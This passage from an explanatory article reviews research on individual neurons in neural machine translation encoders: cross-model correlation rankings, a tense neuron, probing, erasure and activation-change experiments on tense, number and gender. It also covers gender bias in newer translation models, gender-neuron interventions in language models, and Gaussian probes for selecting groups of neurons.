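| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Neuron A's best matches have correlations of 0.95 in network 2 and 0.30 in network 3, while neuron B's have correlations of 0.80 and 0.75. MaxCorr ranks A first because it scores each neuron by its highest value, which is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B. MinCorr uses the lowest value instead, so it ranks B first, with 0.75 against 0.30, because B has a fairly good counterpart in both networks.

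The absolute value signs matter because training does not determine whether a tense neuron is positive for the present or for the past. Dalvi and colleagues used a version of the maximum score, but their printed formula omits the absolute value. Taken literally, that formula would not count D as a match for B.

A network may spread information over many neurons, so it can contain the information in neuron A even if its best match for A is weak. For example, 25 mutually uncorrelated neurons that each have a correlation of 0.2 with A would together predict A perfectly. The third ranking therefore uses linear regression to predict each neuron from all the neurons of another network, and ranks neurons with a small prediction error high. But unless the error is adjusted for scale, a neuron that barely varies will also rank high, whatever it encodes.

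The fourth method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), works with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, rather than single neurons. It first reduces each network's activations to the directions that account for 99% of their variance. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each network, whose values correlate as strongly as possible, and ranks the directions by that correlation.

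Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so Bau's team also compared a network with versions of it saved earlier in training. For an English-Spanish network, 8 of the top 10 neurons and 34 of the top 50 were the same as in the MaxCorr ranking based on other networks. For English-Arabic, the figures were 7 and 33. This is a useful shortcut, and the agreement is better than one might expect, since a neuron could easily resemble its earlier version without resembling any neuron in another network.

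A high correlation may still be weak evidence about single neurons, because when two networks hold similar information, a neuron in one will often correlate to some extent with arbitrary mixtures of neurons in the other. To correct for this, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) subtracted a baseline when it applied the maximum-correlation idea to five Transformer language models. The baseline is the best correlation a neuron reaches after a random rotation mixes the other model's neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) called a neuron universal if it exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. The correction complicates comparisons between models, because the baseline may grow with model size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that this could explain why a medium-sized GPT-2 appeared to have a smaller share of universal neurons than a small one. The translation studies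 subtracted no such baseline, so their correlations show that neurons have counterparts in other models, but not how much better those counterparts match than random mixtures would.

### The tense neuron

For tense, Bau and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 8 in one of the English-Arabic networks. They labelled the tense of the English verbs in the test set and found that this neuron predicted the labels better than any other in its network. It tends to be positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and "recalls", and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published" and "disbursed".

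The first version of the paper, from 2018, gives the neuron an F1 of 0.56. The version published in 2019 gives 0.66 in the text and 0.67 in a table. The neuron's correlations with other networks are the same size in both versions, so the networks probably stayed the same while the scoring changed. The F1 of a parentheses neuron in another English-Arabic network rose from 0.59 to 0.76. Small differences in F1 between neurons are therefore not very meaningful.

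An F1 of 0.67 isn't obviously high. If half the verbs in a test were past tense, a classifier that labeled every verb as past would also score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The paper doesn't specify which label the F1 refers to or whether the test included words without tense. Other neurons in the same table score 0, so guessing evidently doesn't guarantee a good score, but the paper gives no baseline.

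The neuron is correctly negative on "held", an irregular form without "-ed", so Bau's team infer that it responds to context as well as to parts of words. But it responds wrongly to some nouns. It is weakly positive on the plurals "videos" and "punishments", apparently because they end in "-s" like third-person verbs, and positive on "Spreads" where that word is a noun.

"Held" is weaker evidence that the neuron uses context than it seems. The network computes a vector from all the letters of a word, so it could have learned to associate this common word with the past tense. A verb like "put" would be a better test, because its present and past forms are the same and only context shows the tense. The mistake on "Spreads" suggests that the neuron might not do well on that test.

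As with neuron 1902 in the networks of Dalvi's team, the example sentences also leave it unclear whether this neuron tracks tense at all. "Held" comes from phrases such as "7439th meeting, held on 11 May 2015", where it is a participle. "Published" comes from "has published", a present perfect. "Commemorate", which the neuron is also positive on, is an infinitive in "to commemorate". The neuron may distinguish verb forms that usually go with the past from forms that usually go with the present, which would be useful for translating tense but is different from representing when an event took place.

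Bau and colleagues then looked for the neuron most correlated with this one in each of the other 17 networks. The table shows the results, with the networks for each language in the same order across the columns. A neuron's rank is its position in its own network when all 500 neurons are ordered by F1 for tense.

| Target language | Correlation | F1 for tense | Rank for tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (two other networks) | 0.57, 0.66 | 0.43, 0.62 | 3, 1 |
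| French | 0.48, −0.58, −0.69 | 0.46, 0.61, 0.60 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Spanish | 0.56, −0.36, −0.22 | 0.59, 0.46, 0.26 | 1, 3, 8 |
| Russian | −0.39, 0.29, −0.50 | 0.54, 0.08, 0.52 | 1, 27, 1 |
| Chinese | −0.51, −0.18, −0.30 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.28 | 1, 2, 6 |
| English (copying) | −0.03, −0.19, −0.33 | 0, 0, 0.51 | 471, 319, 1 |

In 7 of the 14 other translation networks, the closest match to the tense neuron is also the best neuron for tense, and in 13 of the 14 it is among the ten best. With 500 candidates in each network, that can't be a coincidence. The match is based on activations alone, so it independently supports the label-based score. It doesn't show what the neurons respond to, though, because the correlations cover all words, and neurons that all react to "-ed" and "-s" would match each other just as well.

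The ranks also show that tense isn't always confined to one neuron. The match in the second French network has an F1 of 0.61 and ranks second, so another neuron in that network scores at least as well. In the second Spanish network, at least three neurons reach 0.46. The team doesn't report how much better such neurons would do together.

The tense neuron also scores very differently under MaxCorr and MinCorr. Its strongest match among the 17 networks is 0.69 and its weakest is 0.03. Even without the copying networks, its weakest match is only 0.18, so MinCorr would rank it far lower than a neuron with moderate matches everywhere.

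### Does the target language decide what the encoder keeps?

Bau's team read the table as evidence that tense emerges in networks that translate but not in networks that copy. They add that the Chinese networks match less well, possibly because Chinese doesn't usually mark tense, so the encoder benefits less from representing it. Their numbers only partly support this idea.

One copying network has a tense neuron. Its neuron most similar to the English-Arabic one has an F1 of 0.51, higher than the equivalent neurons in several translation networks, and is the best neuron for tense in that network. In the other two copying networks, the most similar neuron is useless for tense, but hundreds of other neurons in each network rank higher, and the table doesn't include their scores. These two networks may represent tense in a neuron that behaves differently on other words, or spread it over many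 neurons.

The evidence on Chinese is similarly mixed. The average strength of the matches is 0.33 in the Chinese networks, 0.38 in the Spanish and 0.39 in the Russian, but these differences are much smaller than those among the three Spanish networks, which range from 0.22 to 0.56. One Chinese network has a neuron with an F1 of 0.54 for English tense, the same as the best one in the first Russian network. Chinese marks whether an action is completed or in progress, so English tense may still help with the translation.

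Probes on whole vectors don't require finding the right neuron. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) trained encoders on English sentences, either to copy them or to translate them into French, German or Finnish, and then trained a probe to predict the tense of the main verb and the number of its subject. Unlike the neuron studies, it used one vector for the whole sentence. The table gives accuracies for a bidirectional LSTM whose last state serves as that vector, where guessing would score 50%.

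| Training of the encoder | Tense | Number of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Copying English | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Translating into French | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Translating into German | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Translating into Finnish | 88.4% | 86.8% |

The copying network clearly retains tense, but a probe doesn't predict it quite as accurately from this network as from the translation networks. The copying network scores no better than a random one, which scores highly because all these encoders started from pretrained word vectors that already contained tense. Training on translation adds about four points, and the gain is almost the same for each of the three target languages.

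Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, trained LSTM translators from French into Italian, German and English on the same French sentences, then trained separate probes for tense, number and gender. They tested each probe on words that were not in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising vocabulary. The encoders represented tense and number well for all three target languages, but how well they represented gender depended on the target language. Gender was easiest to predict in the network that translated into Italian, where nouns often have the same gender as in French, harder in the one for German, and hardest in the one for English, which doesn't mark gender on nouns.

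To check whether the similarity of French and Italian explained this, Bisazza and Tump replaced all gender-marked Italian words with their masculine forms and retrained the network. Translation quality rose slightly, from 32.6 to 33.2 BLEU, while the accuracy of the gender probe fell sharply. The two languages were as closely related as before, but correct output no longer depended on gender. The experiment provides much better evidence than a comparison between languages because it changes only one property of the target language.

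Belinkov and colleagues found that encoders represent less source grammar when translating into richly inflected languages. Bisazza and Tump, whose result differs, point out that the effect in that study was very small and was measured with tags that combine all the features. A probe for such tags could easily miss a large effect on gender alone. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), which again reports the earlier study's Arabic results, calls the effect of the target language small and acknowledges the contrasting result.

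The target language strongly affects whether an encoder keeps gender, but there is little sign that it affects tense. None of these probing studies included a target language without tense, so the suggestion about Chinese remains untested. The gender pattern fits the ranking of neuron 269, the "gender detector" in an English-Spanish network. It ranks 14th by MaxCorr but isn't among the top 20 by MinCorr, as expected of a neuron with a close counterpart in some networks but not others. Bau's team don't report which networks contain its counterparts, but networks that translate into French would be a natural place to look, and those that translate into Chinese would be a good control.

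### Erasing neurons

To test whether widely shared neurons matter for translation, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual and then set chosen neurons to zero for every word before the decoder ran. They erased more and more neurons, starting from either the top or the bottom of a ranking, and measured BLEU. Dalvi's team did the same with their larger networks.

| Study | Neurons erased | Loss from erasing the top | Loss from erasing the bottom |
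|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, English-Spanish | 50 of 500 (10%) | 15 to 20 BLEU | 2 to 3 BLEU |
| Dalvi and colleagues, three language pairs | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 15 to 20 BLEU | 0.5 BLEU |

The figures for the English-Spanish network apply to MaxCorr, MinCorr and the regression ranking. Removing SVCCA directions reduces performance even faster, by 15 points after five directions. Each direction can combine activity from all 500 neurons, so removing five may disturb far more of the network than zeroing five neurons.

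A loss of 15 to 20 points is large, given that attention, introduced in 2014, had added about 9. But zeroing a neuron can also disrupt the decoder by giving it an unusual input, such as 0 from a neuron that normally stays near 0.6. A ranking could therefore look good just because it puts neurons with large or variable activations first. Dalvi and colleagues tested this by ranking neurons by their variance and by distance from the mean, which requires only one network. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons in these rankings were also in the top 50 of the cross-model ranking, and erasing the top neurons from these rankings did less damage. Recurrence across networks therefore seems to identify something that the size of the activations doesn't.

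### Neurons that track position

Many of the most widely shared neurons are unrelated to grammar. In the English-Spanish network of Bau's team, a word's position in the sentence accounts for 92% of the variance of neuron 464 and 88% of that of neuron 342. These neurons are the top two in both the MaxCorr and MinCorr rankings.

The number of position neurons depends on the ranking method. Of the top 20 neurons for this network, the team attributes position to 4 by MaxCorr, 7 by regression and 13 by MinCorr, but to only one of the top 20 SVCCA directions. MinCorr favours position because it gives high scores only to neurons with a good match in every network. All the networks process English sentences from beginning to end, although translating into Chinese may require different grammar from translating into Spanish. Position is also a single quantity that one neuron can represent, whereas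 a word's identity involves many properties. This probably explains why regression and SVCCA, which combine neurons, find more information about particular words.

Dalvi and colleagues also found position neurons. They trained an LCA probe to predict whether a word is at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. The top neuron's activation rises from strongly negative at the beginning, through zero, to strongly positive at the end. The probe's top position neurons were the same as those from their cross-model ranking. Other neurons near the top of that ranking responded to conjunctions, determiners and punctuation.

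This may help explain why erasing neurons by the part-of-speech ranking hurt their English-French network less than erasing them by the cross-model ranking. Position is of little help in predicting parts of speech, but the decoder may use it to find the next word to translate. Without position signals, the decoder could attend to the wrong words and mistranslate the whole sentence, whereas losing a tense signal might only make a verb ending wrong. This is a conjecture, since neither study examined attention after erasure. Erasing neurons by a ranking from a task about word meanings did slightly more damage than using the part-of-speech ranking, but less than using the cross-model one.

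BLEU is also a poor measure for finding tense neurons. If erasing a neuron turned every "apoyó" into "apoya", each affected sentence would lose one matching word and the longer matching sequences that contain it, and the score would fall only a little. Counting wrong tenses would be more informative, and Bau's team did something similar when they changed the values of tense neurons to alter the output.

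In the English-Spanish network, the neurons that best detect grammatical properties aren't always the ones ranked most important for translation. A neuron that detects plural nouns with an F1 of 0.85 ranks 13th by MaxCorr and the gender detector ranks 14th, so the method found candidates for number and gender without any labels. But the network's best tense detector, neuron 114, isn't in the top 20 by MaxCorr, MinCorr or regression.

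## Changing a neuron to change the translation

After the erasure experiments, Bau and colleagues tried a more specific test. They changed the activation of a tense neuron and checked whether the verb in the translation changed tense, then did the same for number and gender.

Another aim of changing neurons was to correct gender in translations. In September 2018, Google Translate turned a Turkish sentence about a doctor into "he is a doctor" and one about a nurse into "she is a nurse", although the Turkish pronoun "o" has no gender. Someone who knows the person's gender from another source could in principle fix the translation by setting the right neurons.

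### The experiment step by step

The experiment on English-Spanish translation had five steps:

1. Tag the English sentences and their Spanish translations for the property, using Spacy.
2. Match each English word with its Spanish counterpart, using an alignment program trained on 2 million United Nations sentences.
3. Score every encoder neuron by how well its activation on an English word predicts the property of the Spanish counterpart. The score again comes from fitting one bell curve per label.
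4. For every word with the label they want to change, set the top k neurons to a new value and let the decoder translate.
5. Tag the new translation and align it with the English sentence. Count a success if the English word's counterpart now has the desired label.

In "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the verb "supported" gets the label "past" because its Spanish counterpart, "apoyó", is in the past tense. The encoder reads the sentence as usual. Then, if k is 1, the experimenter overwrites one of the 500 numbers in the vector for "supported" and changes nothing else. The change succeeds if the decoder then produces the present-tense "apoya".

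Because the labels come from the Spanish side, the neurons in this experiment aren't necessarily the ones that best predict English grammar.

The protocol mentions only a development set, so the team apparently used the same sentences to choose the neurons, choose the new value and measure success. This can inflate a success rate, though probably not by much for tense, because the team chose one neuron and one setting and counted the results on 4,460 verbs.

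### Choosing the new value

The new activation α depends on the neuron's mean activations for the two labels:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

According to the paper, μ₁ is the mean for the label that the experimenter changes from, μ₂ is the mean for the label that the experimenter changes to, and β controls the size of the change. Suppose a neuron has a mean of −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.5 on present-tense verbs, and the aim is to turn past into present. Then μ₁ − μ₂ is −0.9, and the formula gives these values:

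| β | New activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4 | goes beyond the present mean |
| −1 | 0.5 | lands on the present mean |
| 0 | −0.4 | sets the neuron to the past mean |
| 1 | −1.3 | moves away from the present |

With these definitions, β has to be negative for the change to go toward the desired label. The preprint by Bau and colleagues and the later conference version give the same formula and definitions. Either the team used negative values of β, or the text swaps the two means. The formula makes more sense if μ₁ is the mean of the desired label, because β = 0 then gives that mean and positive values go beyond it. This uncertainty doesn't affect the reported success rates, which come from the translations, but anyone who repeats the experiment needs to check the sign.

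The formula gives the neuron the same new activation for every word, so it also removes any differences between words that the neuron encoded. Researchers later tried shift interventions in multilingual BERT, changing each activation by some amount instead of replacing it.

### Results

The table gives the best success rates for the English-Spanish network.

| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
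|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

For tense, the paper also gives the number of verbs behind each rate. "Both" means the English verb aligned with several Spanish words, with both tenses among them, and "neither" means it aligned with no word in either tense.

| Change | Past | Present | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
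| Past to present | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 |
| Present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 |

The counts match the published rates, with 820 of 1,225 verbs (66.9%) changing from past to present and 1,586 of 3,235 (49.0%) changing from present to past. In most failures, the tense disappeared instead of staying the same. When changing past to present, it disappeared in 25% of cases and stayed purely past in 7%. When changing present to past, it disappeared in 42% and stayed purely present in 8%.

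Bau's team call these cases a partial success. That is reasonable for testing whether the decoder depends on the neuron, but not for controlling the translation, because a user who asks for the past tense doesn't want a verb without tense. Some of these cases may also have nothing to do with the neuron, since a translator can turn an English verb into a Spanish noun or infinitive, and the alignment program can miss the verb. The table of counts has no row for unmodified translations, so we can't tell how many verbs would have had neither tense anyway.

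The paper also reports no control experiment that sets a randomly chosen neuron to an equally unusual value and counts how often the tense changes. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that some of the changes came from general disruption.

However, the tense results provide a partial control. If disruption just made the decoder fall back on a default tense, it could explain a change from past to present or from present to past, but not both. Among verbs that ended up with exactly one of the two tenses, 91% had the desired tense when the aim was the present and 86% when the aim was the past. This is good evidence that the neuron's value affects the choice of tense, even if the neuron responds to something cruder, such as the ending "-ed". The paper gives only overall rates for number and gender, so the same check isn't possible for them.

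At the best setting for tense, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points, compared with 15 to 20 when the team erased 50 neurons. Part of the 2-point loss is unavoidable, because the reference translation still has the original tense. The rest must come from damage to other parts of the sentence, but the BLEU score doesn't show how much of the loss each causes.

### Examples and extreme values

Bau and colleagues illustrate the method with examples they describe as cherry-picked. For number, they changed a neuron whose activation is negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones. They changed it only on "parties" in the phrase "The interested parties".

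| New activation | Spanish output | Approximate meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | open particular | plural |
| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | interested observations | plural |
| −0.25 to 0 | Las partes interesadas | the interested parties | plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | the interested party | singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | interested question | singular |
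| 0.5 and 1 | Gran útil | great useful | singular |

At 0.125 the translation is exactly right, with the article, noun and adjective all singular, even though the experimenter changed only the noun's vector. The team attribute this to the decoder, which has learned which Spanish words go together.

But the range of useful values is narrow. At 0.25 the noun itself changes, and at 0.5 the phrase is nonsense, even though LSTM activations can reach 0.5 without any intervention. So changing the neuron can affect more than number. Either the neuron also helps the decoder identify the noun, or the decoder can't handle this activation in combination with those of the other 499 neurons.

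For tense, the team changed the neuron for "supported" in five translation networks.

| Target language | New activation | Change in the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10 | past to present |
| French | −20 | "a appuyé" to "appuie" |
| Spanish | −3 | "apoyó" to "apoyaba" |
| Spanish | 0 | "apoyó" to "apoya" |
| Russian | −1 | "podderzhal" to "podderzhivaet" |
| Chinese | −50 | "zhichi" to "zhengzai zhichi" (is supporting) |

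The signs differ because a tense neuron can be positive for either tense. The sizes are more surprising, because LSTM activations lie between −1 and 1, so the encoder could never produce 10, −20 or −50. The two means can differ by at most 2, so reaching −50 requires a β with an absolute value above 24.

An activation as extreme as −50 can affect the whole sentence. When the decoder produces another word, it may give "supported" an attention weight of only 0.02, but the neuron then contributes 0.02 × −50 = −1, as much as it normally could if all the attention were on one word. This may be why the Arabic translation also changed elsewhere, from "the efforts of the authorities" to "the efforts that the authorities invest". The example shows that the neuron can affect the verb, but it is weak evidence about what the neuron does at normal values.

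Bau's team again explain the large value for Chinese by its lack of tense marking. The French example casts some doubt on this explanation, because French marks tense on its verbs and the change still used a value of −20, while the Russian example used −1. One example per language is not enough to establish a pattern.

The paper also describes a transition in Spanish from the simple past "apoyó" to the imperfect "apoyaba" to the present "apoya". But if the listed values are the neuron's new activations, they don't follow that order, because the original activation must lie between −1 and 1, and −3 can't fall between it and 0. The neuron apparently affects the choice among the three verb forms, but its activation doesn't correspond to a simple scale from past to present.

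### Why gender is harder to change

The team suggest that the rates for number and gender may be low because these properties are more distributed than tense, so changing a few neurons leaves much of the original information in place. The best results for number and gender came from changing five neurons rather than one, which fits this explanation. But if the spread of information were the only problem, changing more than five should have helped further, and it didn't. Perhaps each additional neuron also carries other information, so the damage to the rest of the translation cancels the benefit.

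The detection scores also fit poorly with a simple version of this explanation. In one English-Spanish network, the best neuron for plural nouns has an F1 of 0.85, while the best one for tense has only 0.59. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because they use English labels and different sets of words. Still, number seems at least as easy to read from a single neuron as tense, but it is harder to change. One neuron can predict a property well while many others carry the same information, and the decoder may use those others instead.

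Some of these copies are probably in the vectors of other words. In "these interested parties have agreed", both "these" and "have" indicate a plural, and by the time the experimenter changes the vector for "parties", the encoder has already passed information about the noun to neighbouring words. The decoder then receives conflicting evidence. Tense often depends on a single verb, so less evidence contradicts a change of tense.

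Changing gender poses an additional problem because most Spanish nouns have only one. A translator can put any ordinary verb into the past or the present, but "autoridad" has no masculine form. To change the gender, the decoder has to use a different noun, as it does in the team's examples. With a more negative activation, "questions" changes from "cuestiones" (feminine) to "temas" (masculine), which is a good translation. "The interested parties" changes from "Las partes interesadas" to "Los partidos interados", but "partidos" usually means political parties or sports matches, and "interados" isn't a Spanish word.

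Many nouns have no suitable synonym of the other gender, so a success rate near 100% would mean that the network was producing wrong words. The protocol also covers every word with the label, apparently including adjectives and articles. If the experimenter changes the gender of "interested" but not of "parties", a decoder that follows Spanish grammar will keep the adjective feminine, and the attempt will count as a failure.

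Errors in tagging and alignment also lower the rates. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) used the same alignment program and Spacy to score Italian translations, and found no detectable gender in 9.4% to 12.8% of cases. Some of these were translation errors. If 12.8% of the Spanish words were impossible to score, the success rate for gender among the rest would be about 24% instead of 21%. So missing labels alone can't explain the low success rate for gender, and the tense experiment reached 67% with the same programs.

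Errors can also raise the rate. If the reference translation has "cuestiones" but the network would have produced "temas" without intervention, this counts as a successful change to masculine. A wrong gender tag can have the same effect. Measuring the intervention's effect requires comparing the 21% with the rate for unmodified translations, which the paper doesn't give.

The fixed gender of nouns seems to best explain why gender is harder to change than number, because number isn't fixed in the same way. Redundant information in other neurons and words is more likely to explain why both are harder to change than tense. Repeating the experiment only on nouns for people that have two forms, such as "doctor" and "doctora", could separate these explanations. It would also test the practical aim more fairly, since the 21% comes from United Nations text, where many nouns refer to things and institutions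 rather than people. In MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope*, Belinkov suggested that such interventions might eventually reduce gender bias, but called the method "still a work in progress".

### Gender errors in newer translation models

Gender errors persist in decoder-only language models, which many recent translation systems use. These models have no separate encoder and process the English sentence and its translation as one continuous text. Manna and colleagues tested three of them, each with 7 billion parameters, on translation from English to Italian. Llama 2 is a general language model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on multilingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained to follow translation instructions. The team compared the three with earlier results for three encoder-decoder models.

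Manna's team used sentences from Stanovsky's team in which a pronoun indicates the gender of a person with a certain job. But a model that always makes librarians female will get some of these sentences right without using the pronoun. Manna's team therefore also measured minimal pair accuracy. They paired sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", and counted a pair as correct only if both translations had the right gender. Here, the model has to produce "la bibliotecaria" for "she" and "il bibliotecario" for "he".

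| Model | Design | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | decoder-only | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | decoder-only | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | decoder-only | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| OPUS-MT | encoder-decoder | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | encoder-decoder | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% |
| mBART | encoder-decoder | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% |

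Even the best model adapted its translation to the pronoun in fewer than 40% of pairs. To measure the models' default gender, the team replaced "he" and "she" with "they". Among translations with a detectable gender, Llama 2 used the masculine in 85.3%, TowerBase in 85.6% and TowerInstruct in 75.2%. So training on instructions reduced the masculine default, though accuracy for men also fell by 5.5 points.

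The team also measured how much attention the models give to a feminine pronoun while producing the Italian word for the job, using only pairs that the models had translated correctly. In one part of layer 15, the average weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came with TowerBase, which was no better than Llama 2 at translating gender. A model can therefore give more attention to the relevant word without using it to choose the right gender. Manna's team acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational, because they didn't change the attention weights and observe the effect.

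Results in speech translation are similar. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* reports some errors in sentences with complicated agreement. In one, "woman" and "she" referred to somebody else and may have led the model to make "adult" feminine. An intervention on one noun would have to overcome such cues.

Llama 2 and the Tower models are no longer among the strongest systems, but newer models have the same tendency. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. All the models, including GPT-5, favoured masculine forms of occupations. In Spanish, GPT-5's choices correlated with the actual proportions of men and women in each job (above 0.4), so it had some information about occupations but still used the masculine too often. *ConGA* (2026) found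 a masculine default in both translation models it tested on English sentences without gender cues.

### Changing gender neurons in language models

None of these 2026 translation studies changed individual neurons. The recent evidence on changing them comes from language models that rewrite or continue English text. In this research, "neuron" usually has a different meaning. It is one of the intermediate values in the feed-forward block of a Transformer layer, which turns a word's vector into a longer list of such values before computing its output.

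*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for neurons specific to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral English. The researchers ran labelled sentences through Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and compared each neuron's activations for one gender with its activations for the other two. Each neuron's score combines the difference in mean activation relative to the spread, the same difference relative to the mean for the other two genders, and the difference in how often the neuron is active.

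A neuron had to pass several thresholds to be selected for a gender. For example, its mean activations had to differ by at least half a standard deviation, as with means of 0.3 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The odds of the neuron being active also had to be about twice as high for that gender.

The team then asked each model to rewrite sentences in a given gender, with and without masking the neurons of the other two genders. They measured the share of masculine, feminine and neutral words in the output. The table gives the change in percentage points on the larger of their two datasets.

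| Model | Requested gender | Masculine words | Feminine words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 | masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 | neutral | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 | feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 | masculine | +0.33 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 | neutral | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

The share of words in the requested gender rose in five of the six cases, but the effects are small. In 20-word sentences, a rise of 0.17 percentage points means one more feminine word in about every 30 sentences, and a rise of 0.89 points means one in about every 6. The results also depend on the thresholds. On the smaller dataset, the share of feminine words rose by 0.07 points with the default settings but fell by 0.01 points when the required difference was 0.7 standard deviations instead of 0.5, so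 the rise may be noise.

Human ratings were more favourable. Two annotators judged 200 outputs with masking and 200 without, not knowing which were which. The first found the requested gender in 99.0% of outputs with masking and 85.4% without, and the second in 94.4% and 86.9%. The first rated the preservation of meaning slightly higher with masking (100%, up from 98.0%), but the second rated it lower (85.9%, down from 93.4%). The clear improvement in gender is hard to reconcile with the tiny changes in word counts, though a single wrong pronoun can make a sentence fail.

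Masking neurons chosen by an earlier method, sNeuron-TST, can have much larger effects. When Llama 3.1 was prompted for feminine sentences, masking these neurons lowered the share of feminine words in its output by 4.37 points and raised the masculine share by 3.54 points. Both changes went in the wrong direction, so a large effect on gendered words doesn't show that a method has found the right neurons.

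*GKnow* (2026) includes the random control that the translation experiment lacked. It replaced the activations of the top 10 and top 50 gender neurons in Llama and Olmo, another language model, with their means, and measured the probability of words of each gender. Most of the changes were statistically significant, whereas setting 10 or 50 random neurons to zero in Llama had no significant effect. The control used zeros instead of means, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes general disruption to the model a less likely explanation. Some of the neurons in Olmo also have a recognisable role, such as one that suppresses female pronouns and the noun "woman".

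Changing a model's whole vector affects gender much more reliably. In an experiment on Llama 2, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) counted how often words of the desired gender became more probable than words of the original gender. Adjusting the vector's mean achieved this in 81.4% of cases, and the paper's own method did so in 99.2%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 21% for Spanish, because Llama 2 only had to give one set of English words a higher probability than another and didn't have to produce a new noun. With the paper's method, a probe's accuracy in identifying the person's profession from the vector fell from 56.2% to 49.5%.

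## Ranking by Gaussian probes and by differences of means

When Bau and colleagues changed number and gender in Spanish translations, they got their best results with five neurons, which they chose by scoring each neuron on its own. This can produce a poor group, because the five best neurons may all carry the same information, and a neuron with a low score may be useful in combination with others. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) introduced a probe that can score any group of neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) proposed a ranking that uses only each neuron's mean activation for each label and needs no probe. Both papers studied language models, but the methods require only activations and labels, so these also apply to the encoder of a translation network.

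### The problem of choosing a group

The aim is to find the group C of at most k neurons that gives the highest value of

Σᵢ log P(vᵢ | activations of word i in C)

where vᵢ is the correct label of word i and the sum runs over words outside the probe's training data. This quantity, the log-likelihood, is never above zero, and it gets closer to zero as the probe gives the correct labels higher probabilities.

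There are too many groups of neurons to test them all. Torroba Hennigen's team studied BERT vectors with 768 neurons, which form 294,528 pairs, about 75 million groups of three and about 10⁷⁹ groups of 50. Finding the best group is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Each group also needs its own probe, because the best weight for one neuron depends on which others are in the group.

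A greedy search tests far fewer groups. It picks the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds whichever neuron forms the best group with those already chosen. To choose 50 of 768 neurons, it tests 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 groups. Training that many neural probes for a single property is still impractical, so the team looked for a probe they could train once and use for any group.

### One probe for every group

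Their solution extends the bell curves that Bau's team fitted to single neurons. For each label v, the Gaussian probe stores a vector μᵥ with the mean activation of every neuron, and a covariance matrix Sᵥ, which records how much each neuron varies and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The height of the resulting multivariate normal distribution for a vector h is

N(h; μᵥ, Sᵥ) = |2πSᵥ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (h − μᵥ)ᵀ Sᵥ⁻¹ (h − μᵥ))

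If πᵥ is the share of words with label v, the probability of that label is

P(v | h) = πᵥ N(h; μᵥ, Sᵥ) / Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Sₖ)

where the sum runs over all labels k. With a single neuron, this is the formula that Bau's team used.

Suppose an encoder has three neurons with these invented values for past-tense verbs:

| | Mean | Covariance with neuron 1 | Covariance with neuron 2 | Covariance with neuron 3 |
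|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −0.30 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.27 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so each neuron has a standard deviation of 0.3. Neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and neuron 3 varies independently of both.

To get a probe for neurons 1 and 3 alone, the researcher deletes the row and column for neuron 2. This leaves means of −0.30 and −0.15, variances of 0.090 and a covariance of 0. Doing the same in the table for present-tense verbs completes the new probe. The probe doesn't need retraining, because removing neuron 2 doesn't affect the mean of neuron 1 or its covariance with neuron 3. The weights of a linear probe can change when a neuron is removed.

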